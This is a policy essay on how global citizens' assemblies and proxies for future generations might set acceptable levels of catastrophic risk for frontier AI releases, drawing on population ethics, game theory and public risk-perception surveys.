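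In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission adopted draft articles that fit AI more closely. They would require governments to notify and consult about activities with even a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which describes a frontier model well. But the articles are not binding, and they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences". A developer could argue that this excludes software, though that would be hard to defend once a model had helped someone make a biological virus.

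The Espoo Convention doesn't list AI models, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. Under a similar duty for frontier models, the American government would have to notify every other government before a release, publish the risk assessment and take comments from foreign citizens. An American panel could hear some of those citizens as witnesses. People abroad would have more of a hearing than they do now, and Americans would have to answer them, but a release still wouldn't require their consent.

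### A lottery of the whole world

Organisers could draw the panel from the whole world instead of consulting foreigners. In an assembly of 100 with seats in proportion to population, India would hold about 18 seats, China about 17 and the United States about 4. A country would need about 80 million people to expect one seat. In a pure lottery, Britain would have a 57% chance of getting any member, and the Netherlands, home of the company whose machines print the most advanced chips, would have about a 20% chance. A limit on AI could pass by 79 to 21 even if every American and Chinese member voted against it.

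In 2021 a group of civil society organisations tried a lottery of this kind for climate change. Global Assembly (2022), the organisers' own summary, acknowledges that they had no mandate, because no international institution had asked for a global assembly. A computer picked 100 points on the map, weighted by population, with a cap on the number in the largest countries. China and India got 18 points each and the United States 5. Local organisations then found four to six candidates near each point, and a second lottery chose one of them, balancing the assembly by sex, age, education and attitude to climate change. Ninety-nine people took part, and 98 stayed to the end of the 68 hours of online meetings. One of the funders gave £100,000, according to the Gulbenkian Foundation's *Global Citizens Assembly*.

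Local recruitment was less random than the choice of locations. In their evaluation of the project, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) found that some of the local recruiters chose people they knew, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation. Lockdowns prevented recruiters from knocking on doors, and one in Latin America thought it unsafe to approach strangers in the street. The 100 points also fell in only 49 countries and missed Haiti and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change.

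Taking part was much harder for some members than for others. The assembly worked in English, and 64% of members needed a translator. One member from South Asia, who understood Hindi, noticed that a man translating for a Hindi speaker was giving his own opinions instead of hers. A woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her translator, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Each member received $600, which some had to spend on equipment or a safe place to connect.

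The members' backgrounds varied more than their arguments did. Before the assembly, 32% of them had said that climate change was not a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues found neither climate denial nor deep criticism of capitalism in the discussions they analysed. They suspect that the experts who framed the material had narrowed the debate. Members watched recorded testimony, had little chance to question the witnesses, and tended to see the facilitators as teachers. The organisers of an assembly on AI would have to decide how much time to give experts who think extinction is a real danger and those who think it is a fantasy, and that choice could strongly influence the result.

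The evaluators were not entirely independent, since their research centre was a founding partner of the project and Nicole Curato chaired one of the project's advisory committees. But they still published plenty of unflattering findings. They also interviewed mainly disadvantaged members, so the typical member may have had fewer difficulties.

Members presented their declaration on the first day of the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had praised the assembly as a practical way to speed up action. Curato and colleagues concluded that it had become a potential player in climate governance but had also shown how hard it is to influence negotiations and policy.

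The next assembly, on food and climate, had more political support. Iswe Foundation's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* announced official backing from Brazil, which was chairing the COP30 climate summit. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, 105 people from more than 60 countries took part. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* records that they met online for 14 three-hour sessions between January 17 and March 14, 2026. The lottery slightly favoured the global South and places vulnerable to climate change. An assembly on AI that did the same would give even fewer seats to the countries that build frontier models.

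The assembly's members agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support. Rich Wilson, whose foundation convenes the assembly, describes the results in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). Support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the sessions, which Wilson takes as proof that people reach these views on their own when they have time and evidence. That may be right, but the same shift would appear if the choice of experts had steered members, as it may have done in 2021. Wilson leaves governments to decide whether to act on the recommendations.

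The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Where everyone on Earth can take part* lists AI among the subjects its organisers want to take up. They also support the Citizens' Track on AI, which published recommendations in July 2026 on how the next UN dialogue on AI governance could include citizens.

A company could also give a global assembly power without waiting for any government. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested adding such an assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the appointed directors with it, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*. The assembly could refuse a release by OpenAI, but other companies could still release their models.

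### Whether a neutral assembly could slow the race

Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a race between the American and Chinese governments. The usual argument against binding rules for American companies is that China would win if they slowed down, so ending the race between governments would remove the companies' best excuse for avoiding such rules.

They argue that both races resemble Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each hunter could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter goes after it only for fear that someone else will. The stag stands for a pace of development slow enough to be safe, and the hare for the lead that one country could take by racing alone.

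Some invented numbers show how this differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table gives the value of each result to one of two rivals:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. A government should therefore hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly to help provide that confidence as a neutral witness. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 2 + 3*q* on average, which is more than 4*q* however sure the government is. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness would not change either government's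 choice.

Much therefore depends on how much a government values a lead. Asked about calls for a slowdown, Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that "I want to keep it that way", according to Hendrix. He seems to rate a lead at 5, above the 4 for a shared slowdown. Landemore and Tang would reply that the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. If a lead is worth 5 when all goes well and a catastrophe is worth 0, racing alone is worse than a shared slowdown only if it carries more than a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the government rates a catastrophe at −95, a chance above 1% is enough. Governments that disagree about the danger therefore face different payoffs, and those that think it small have no reason to want assurance that others will slow down too.

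Even in a true stag hunt, a citizens' assembly may not be the right witness. Its members could not detect a hidden training run and would have to rely on inspectors. Rivals have also checked on each other without a neutral party. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's missile bases. The US government might doubt the neutrality of an assembly with 17 or 18 members who live under the Chinese government. In 2021, recruiters in authoritarian countries found it difficult even to approach strangers about a political event, and members from such countries might not feel free to contradict their rulers.

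The governments most able to slow AI could also ignore the assembly. Landemore expects countries that refuse a global text on AI to lose cooperation and reputation, but the United States and China would lose less than most because they would still have their own frontier developers. An assembly might have more influence on American policy through American voters. In the five polls from 2026 that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and candidates who share that view could cite a careful judgement from a world assembly. China has no national election in which voters could support such candidates.

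## Speaking for future generations when extinction is possible

An assembly drawn from every country would still leave out everybody not yet born. They cannot accept or refuse a risk beforehand, and with most long-lasting dangers they can only complain later. If the waste at Eurajoki leaks in the year 4000, people there can blame the 20 councillors who agreed to take it. But if humanity goes extinct, the people who would have lived never exist, so it is hard to say that the decision to take the risk wronged them.

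A panel that counts only the living may accept far more risk, and wait much less time for a safer model, than one that also counts the people who might come after them. Whether to count future people is therefore worth settling, even though killing 8 billion living people is bad enough.

### Harm without a victim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out the person-affecting view, on which an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. This view protects some people who are not yet alive. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. Leaving the glass harms the child, even though the child did not yet exist. Parfit also rejects the economists' practice of discounting later harms by a fixed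 percentage a year, under which, at a rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

Burying the glass safely would have spared that same child. Large decisions are different because they change who is born. Every person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a month later would have had a different child. A policy that changes where people work and whom they meet also changes when they conceive, and after a century or two nobody alive would have existed under the alternative. Parfit asks how many people could truly say they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

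Suppose a community can conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The people in those worse centuries still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had conserved. So the choice is worse for no one, and on the person-affecting view it isn't wrong. Parfit and most others who consider the case find that hard to believe. The non-identity problem is to explain what is wrong with the choice.

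Saying that the later people had a right to something better does not help much, because people who owe their existence to a bad decision may waive any right it violated. Parfit recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when she had him, and his early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive and denied that she had wronged him.

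Parfit answers by comparing outcomes without looking for a victim. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. He considers the objection to a policy that leads to the worse outcome just as strong as if the policy had harmed particular people. A panel that agreed with him could have duties to future generations without knowing who they will be.

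Extinction, however, reduces the number of future people to zero, and in 1984 Parfit had not found a principle he could accept for choices that change how many people will exist. The obvious candidate is to prefer the outcome with more total happiness. This principle makes extinction an enormous loss, but it also implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than 10 billion people who all live very well. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

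He also wrote that the problem "should if possible be concealed" from people deciding whether to expand nuclear power, which might cause catastrophes in the distant future. He reasoned that they would be more likely to decide rightly if they wrongly believed that a risky policy was against the interests of its eventual victims. The organisers of a citizen panel could hardly follow this advice, because a panel's claim to decide for others rests partly on its members having heard the arguments, so organisers who hid an inconvenient one would be making the decision themselves.

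### What the end of humanity adds to eight billion deaths

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. He thought non-utilitarians could share this view. Someone who cares more about science, art and progress towards a just world than about happiness could agree, since the greatest achievements may be far in the future.

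Suppose a panel must choose between model A, which carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and model B, which carries a 2% chance of killing 99% of people, after which the survivors rebuild. If the panel counts only deaths among people now alive, it should prefer A, which causes 80 million expected deaths to B's roughly 158 million, but on Parfit's view it should prefer B. OpenAI's 2025 framework would not help the panel choose, because its definition of severe harm does not treat extinction separately.

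The gap looks enormous when expressed in numbers. A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated, on what he considers conservative assumptions, that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. This assumes a billion people at a time, each living about a century, for a billion years. Häggström replaces the 8 billion with this figure, which raises the expected toll to 10 billion, more than the number of people alive today.

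One good reason to distrust this product is that it can be enormous even when the probability is tiny. Population estimates that allow for settling other galaxies or for digital minds are far higher, and *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites one of 10<sup>52</sup> people. With that many lives at stake, even a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> would mean 10<sup>22</sup> expected deaths. Häggström suspects that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. If so, a rule against taking such risks would forbid crossing the street, and nobody could live by it.

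The estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> also assumes that humanity will survive all other dangers for a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom that essay argues against, objects that calculations of this kind ignore later dangers. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 1% per century, humanity will last 100 more centuries on average. At a billion people per century, that makes 10<sup>11</sup> future people, and the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk is 100,000 lives instead of 10 billion. A defender of the larger figure can reply that humanity might become permanently safe. A 1% chance of that would raise the expected loss to about 100 million lives. So the expected loss depends mostly on a guess about the distant future that no panel could check.

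Calling these losses "deaths" also assumes that failing to create a person is as bad as killing one, which the person-affecting view denies. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the subject, reports the worry that governments could use such large stakes to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule. Other critics fear that a focus on hypothetical lives draws attention away from people already suffering, particularly marginalised and indigenous peoples.

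Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, but now considers it "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI. If an AI might kill everyone by 2030, there is little need to argue about people a million years from now. That seems right for large risks, because a 1% chance of extinction already means 80 million expected deaths among the living. For a risk of one in a million, how much weight a panel gives to future people could easily change its decision.

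### How lay people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* that Parfit was right about what most people think. They asked 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the gap between no catastrophe and 80% or the gap between 80% and 100% was greater. Those who chose the second gap found extinction "uniquely bad".

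The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. The table gives the share in each who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people, with no further comment | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
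| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually think about the victims, most of whom would already die in a catastrophe that killed 80% of the population. More participants noticed the additional loss from extinction itself when the victims were zebras, or when people became sterile and nobody died, though the American result for sterility could be due to chance. The percentages exclude participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order, who were 17% of the British participants who read the plain version and about a third of the students.

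The effect of the reminder may be the most important result for a citizen panel. A few sentences pointing out that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people, but not from losing everyone, roughly doubled the share in both countries. Whoever writes a panel's briefing could have a similar influence by including or omitting such a passage. The reminder is true, so including it seems fair. The promise of a utopia is speculation, and a developer's witness would have an interest in making it.

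Witnesses who have devoted themselves to preventing extinction may not realise how unusual their view of it is. Schubert and colleagues found that, of the 28 such people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 24 considered extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. Members of the public who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were also more likely to give this answer. Deliberation might therefore move a panel the same way, but nobody has shown that it would.

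*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) followed up with different questions and did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. About two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than 10% in either country called it good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. People may recognise such reasons on a list without thinking of them unprompted, which would fit the earlier results.

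In another of their experiments, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. The lesson did not make them give extinction higher priority against health care or education, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%. A panel would have much more time, but the result suggests that showing members Häggström's multiplication would not necessarily lead them to adopt its conclusion. They may care more about people who are suffering now. It is also unclear how much the public values extra happy lives as such. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Population ethical intuitions* that people think adding a happy person makes the world better, but the Americans whom Schubert and colleagues asked were close to neutral.

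### Members who speak as people of 2060

A panel could take future people into account by asking some of its members to speak for them. The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has developed this method under the name Future Design. *Future Design* (Saijo, 2019) describes how he proposed a "Ministry of the Future", in which some living people would negotiate with the rest on behalf of a later generation. A colleague then pointed out that the Iroquois had long considered important decisions from the standpoint of the seventh generation.

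Saijo and colleagues first tested the idea of having someone speak for future generations with a game, described in RSA's *Can people be encouraged to take the needs of their distant descendants* (2021). A group of three people chooses between $36 and $27. If they take the $36, both amounts fall by $9 for the next group, which then chooses between $27 and $18. If they take the $27, the next group has the same choice they had. Four successive groups receive $90 in total if each takes the larger amount and $108 if each takes the smaller. Only seven of 25 groups (28%) took the smaller amount. The researchers then randomly picked one member of each group to negotiate for future generations. More than twice as many groups then took the smaller amount, according to Intergenerational Foundation's *Designing the world with future generations in mind* (2022).

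That is a large effect for such a simple change, although the sacrifice was only $9 shared among three people. The game also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the next group exists whatever the present one does. A greedy choice makes identifiable people poorer, at worst leaving them with little or nothing. The game therefore cannot show how a member would speak for people who might never exist.

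Yahaba, a town of about 28,000 people, tried the method on a real decision in 2015, after Japan's Cabinet Office asked local governments for plans reaching to 2060. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describes four groups of five or six residents. Two groups discussed the town's future as themselves, and the other two as people living there in 2060. The two pairs of groups produced clearly different visions, but with so few groups, some of the difference could have come from who happened to be in them. Much of the research also comes from people involved in the movement. Hara, Sugino and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making*, studied deliberation in the town, and their team included Saijo and a member of the town's administration.

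When extinction is possible, this role could bias a panel towards approval. A resident who speaks as someone living in 2060 assumes that Yahaba will still have residents. Likewise, a panel member who speaks as someone living in 2125 assumes that people survived the release of a dangerous model. That person might thank the panel for a century of better medicine, even though the release could have killed everyone. Organisers could correct for this by asking the member to speak for everyone who might be alive in 2125, and by stating the chance that nobody will be.

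### Commissioners, reserved votes and who controls them

Some countries have given the task to an official instead. In 2001, Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations, who could delay a bill by asking for time to assess it. Parliament let the post lapse in 2006 and later abolished it. Hungary created a similar post, an ombudsman who took office in 2008, but reduced it to a deputy's job with weaker powers in 2012. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations that they must answer in public, but who cannot block a decision.

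Other proposals would change who votes or how votes are counted. The political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested in 1996 that a legislature should include representatives of future generations, elected by the environmental movement. Kristian Skagen Ekeli, a Norwegian philosopher, would let a third of legislators delay a law that might seriously harm future generations until after the next election. Under a similar rule, 34 members of a panel of 100 could delay a model's release. If reserved seats were allotted by population, 10<sup>16</sup> future people would outnumber the living by more than a million to one, and their representatives would take all 100 seats. People alive today would have to choose any smaller share, and in a close vote their choice could decide the outcome.

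The most serious objection to such proxies is that the people they speak for cannot correct or dismiss them. Lafont's complaint that outsiders must blindly defer to a panel applies even more strongly here. A child's guardian also decides for someone who cannot yet consent, but a court can remove the guardian, and the child may later sue. Someone who dislikes AI for other reasons could claim to be speaking for future people, and none of them could deny it. Supervision by living people helps only partly, because they are the people a proxy is supposed to restrain. Israel's parliament got rid of its commissioner, and a government eager to win an AI race could do the same.

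This is a stronger objection to giving proxies votes than to letting them argue, because the other members can judge an advocate's reasons without believing that the advocate has any special authority. A right to delay a decision falls between the two. It gives the panel time to reconsider, but a proxy who could renew the delay indefinitely would in effect have a veto.

Future people may also want different things from one another. In Parfit's example, people living in 2100 would be glad that the community had used up its resources, whereas an advocate for the people of 2400 would object. A proxy for "the future" would have to choose between them, and setting a date such as 2060 favours those who come soonest. Extinction is the easiest case, because anyone with a life worth living has reason to be glad that humanity survived. But future people could disagree about nearly everything else that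 AI might change, including how much work should be left for humans.

### What later generations lose by waiting

Future people could also lose if caution delays the benefits of AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues for speed for the sake of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

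In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for risks up to about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would still be 33%. He adds that waiting is often worthwhile when safety research is reducing the risk, though usually for less than ten years.

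This calculation leaves out future generations, as Bostrom acknowledges. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people would not risk everyone's death for a longer life, and that many care about their descendants. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a project this momentous should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom once reached nearly the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. He argued that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years (Bostrom 2003), so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in a billion. The reduction must be much larger if only people alive today count. About 170,000 people die each day, so if superintelligence would have saved them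 all, a year's delay means about 62 million more deaths, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Counting only those deaths, the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile.

An advocate for the whole of the future should therefore nearly always favour waiting, unless waiting makes extinction more likely. That might happen if capable AI would have helped to stop an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, or if a less careful developer would use the time to take the lead. The non-identity problem weakens the opposing case for speed, because a delay changes who is born, and people born long afterwards cannot say that they would have been better off without it. But children due within the next year or so will be born whatever a panel decides, and a long delay could mean that a cure comes too late for some of them. Their advocate might therefore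 ask for a release that an advocate for the people of 2400 would oppose.

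## Finding out how much catastrophic risk people will tolerate

A panel setting *p\** would need a way to arrive at a number. Researchers can try to find out how much risk people alive today will bear, though they cannot survey the people of 2400. They have inferred tolerance from the risks people already run and have also asked people directly. Both methods developed during the debates over nuclear power, and both are hard to apply to harms as large, and probabilities as small, as those at issue with AI.

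### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had, by trial and error, reached a reasonable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar technologies. If so, accident records would show how much risk people accept. Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for each activity and compared them with its benefit in dollars. He measured the benefit of a hobby such as skiing by what people spent on it, and the benefit of electricity by how much it added to the average income.

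*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) summarizes Starr's conclusions. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk they would accept rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as valuable could be eight times as dangerous. They also seemed to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks. Frontier AI is an involuntary risk for nearly everyone, so on Starr's figures the public should tolerate very little of it.

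Otway and Cohen then repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different answers. Part of the evidence for the cube rule was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But miners would earn something even in a safe job, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for that, risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay. The curve for involuntary risks relied on only four points: driving, commercial flying, electricity and natural hazards, though many people would call driving and flying voluntary. Starr had no benefit figure for natural hazards and placed that point arbitrarily. The other three points fit a sixth power, which would let an activity twice as valuable be 64 times as dangerous. The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also cross, so no single ratio between them, including 1,000, means much.

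The dollar figures were no more reliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much poorer the country would be without it, while Otway and Cohen used the industry's output and estimated at most $100. Otway and Cohen accepted that people tolerate more risk when they can control or avoid it, and noted that Starr had included caveats that others left out.

A more basic problem is that accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but not how dangerous people thought it was or what alternatives they had. The method also assumes that past attitudes will last. It can hardly be applied to AI catastrophes, because none has been recorded, and no one would survive human extinction to record it.

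### Asking people what they would accept

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate how risky and how beneficial 30 activities and technologies were. Participants also judged how much safer each would have to become, or how much more dangerous it could be, for its risk to be just acceptable. Finally, they rated the risks on nine qualities, such as whether people took them voluntarily and whether they inspired dread.

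Participants saw little systematic relationship between the activities' existing risks and benefits, and thought most of the risks too high. This counts against Starr's assumption that society had already struck an acceptable balance. But when participants adjusted each risk to a level they could accept, they allowed more risk for the more beneficial activities. The nine qualities reduced to two dimensions. One was roughly how new and poorly understood a hazard was, and the other was how likely it was to kill if something went wrong. Both helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit, and frontier AI would presumably score high on each.

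Seventy-six members of a civic group are not a representative sample of the American public. The method also assumes that people already have a risk tolerance to report, but Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed the psychological and political research and doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk.

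Economists can avoid both methods by calculating what people ought to accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what chance of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for the faster growth that AI might bring. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Using a similar model in 2024, Charles Jones found that a society might rationally accept about a 33% chance of extinction under one common assumption about this, but only about 4% under another. The calculation therefore still depends on a value judgement, because somebody has to choose the assumption.

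### Why tiny chances of vast harm are hard to judge

In a study that Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman published in 2001, people read about a chemical plant that might release a deadly gas. Each participant saw only one figure for the yearly risk, either one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million, and had nothing to compare it with. All three groups considered the plant about equally safe, although the highest risk was 100 times the lowest. A panel that behaved the same way would give much the same answer about a risk of one in 10,000 as about one in a million, so the limit in its report might be whichever number the organisers had mentioned.

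Answers can be just as insensitive to the size of the harm. In a survey from the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of $80 to keep 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. (Exxon, which faced claims based on such surveys after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for the research.) The problem doesn't fully go away when human lives are at stake. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. People seemed to care about the proportion saved. If they judged AI risk the same way, extinction might stand out, but a disaster that killed 10 million people, about 0.1% of humanity, would look minor.

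How a question is asked can change the answer by several orders of magnitude. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has described asking members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5%. When the researchers first gave examples of rare events and asked for an answer in the form "one in so many", the median was one in 15 million. Wording also affects the answers of AI researchers. A 2023 survey discussed in AI Impacts' *FAQ* randomly assigned them different versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% when the question mentioned only future advances in AI, but 10% when it specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

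Dread has a similar effect. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. The median was $1 when the chance of losing it was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. People found the thought of the shock so unpleasant that its probability hardly mattered. *Risk Within Reason* treats such reactions as a flaw in how society manages danger, with too much weight on vivid, improbable risks and on those from frontier technologies, and too little on cars and diet.

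Not all of this is a mistake, though. In a follow-up to the 1978 study, League members rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts put it 20th. Yet the members also estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list. They rated it so risky because they were thinking of what could happen in a bad year. Treating a chance of sudden mass death as worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths is a value judgement, which is the kind of judgement a panel exists to make.

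Feelings about AI may also keep people from weighing its risks and benefits separately. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), respondents rated 71 statements about what AI might do, and they tended to see the riskier ones as less beneficial (a correlation of −0.52). A panel member who disliked a model might therefore avoid the trade-off by deciding that its benefits were small.

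Some aids help people judge small probabilities. Kunreuther and colleagues got people to tell such probabilities apart by describing in some detail familiar dangers, such as car accidents, at different points on the probability scale. A risk ladder does this visually by listing hazards in order of probability. In a 2001 study by Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham, people without any aid would pay little more for a large cut in their risk of dying in a car accident than for a small one. Among people who saw the risks as coloured dots in a field of 25,000, the amount they would pay rose roughly in proportion to the cut.

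These aids can also steer people. In experiments with ladders for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, the same risk worried people more when it appeared on a higher rung. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that there is a one-in-10 chance the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison conveys the size of the number very well, but a passenger can get off the plane, and the benefit is only a journey. A panel would therefore also need other comparisons, including some from medicine, where patients accept high risks for a chance of a cure.

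### What surveys on AI have asked

Most polls about the dangers of AI measure how worried people are. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Austin notes that 86% in the same poll would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

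None of these results is a value of *p\**. Someone can be very worried about AI and still accept a 5% chance of catastrophe in exchange for a cure for cancer. Someone else might be calm because they think the chance is one in a billion, but would object strongly if they thought it was one in a million.

People can believe that AI is likely to cause extinction without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Those who thought extinction likely but did not prioritise AI may doubt that politicians can do anything, or may have ticked "likely" without much thought, so the poll does not establish that they tolerate the risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested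 messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did the least to mobilise them in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential.

A survey of 933 Australians in 2025 came closer to measuring tolerance. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a trade in which AI would solve climate change and extend lifespans by 20 years. Half the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return. Bostrom's simple model allows a risk of up to 33% for the 20 extra years alone, without counting any benefit to the climate. Either these Australians value something that the model leaves out, or they were refusing to gamble with everyone's lives whatever the odds. Their answer doesn't distinguish between the two, because it doesn't show whether they would also refuse a risk of one in a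 million. The other half were apparently willing to consider a 1% risk, which is more than any regulator would allow from a power station.

About 80% of the survey's respondents would also support waiting ten years for advanced AI if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. If AI could have prevented every death in those ten years, nearly 8% of the world's population would die because of the delay. Cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points would save fewer lives on average, even if the catastrophe were extinction. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had made those deaths as vivid as the catastrophe.

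Noetel's headline figure is weaker evidence. It compares expert forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 with the risk of death in commercial aviation, about one in 30 million per flight, because 94% of respondents wanted AI to be at least that safe. But the aviation risk applies to each flight and to people who chose to board. Converting it to the risk of a single worldwide event over 75 years requires further assumptions, and few people who say they want AI to be as safe as flying have made that calculation.

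Another survey, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), asked 111 American security specialists what chance of catastrophe would be worth accepting for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. Most were current or former government officials, and respondents could decline to name a limit. The survey ran between April and July 2026 and, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths. The survey report's foreword cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who had to decide in 1942 how large a risk of igniting the atmosphere would be enough to stop the Manhattan Project. The novelist Pearl Buck later reported his limit as about three in a million.

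| Highest acceptable risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 5% or more | 26% (including 12% who chose 20% or more) |
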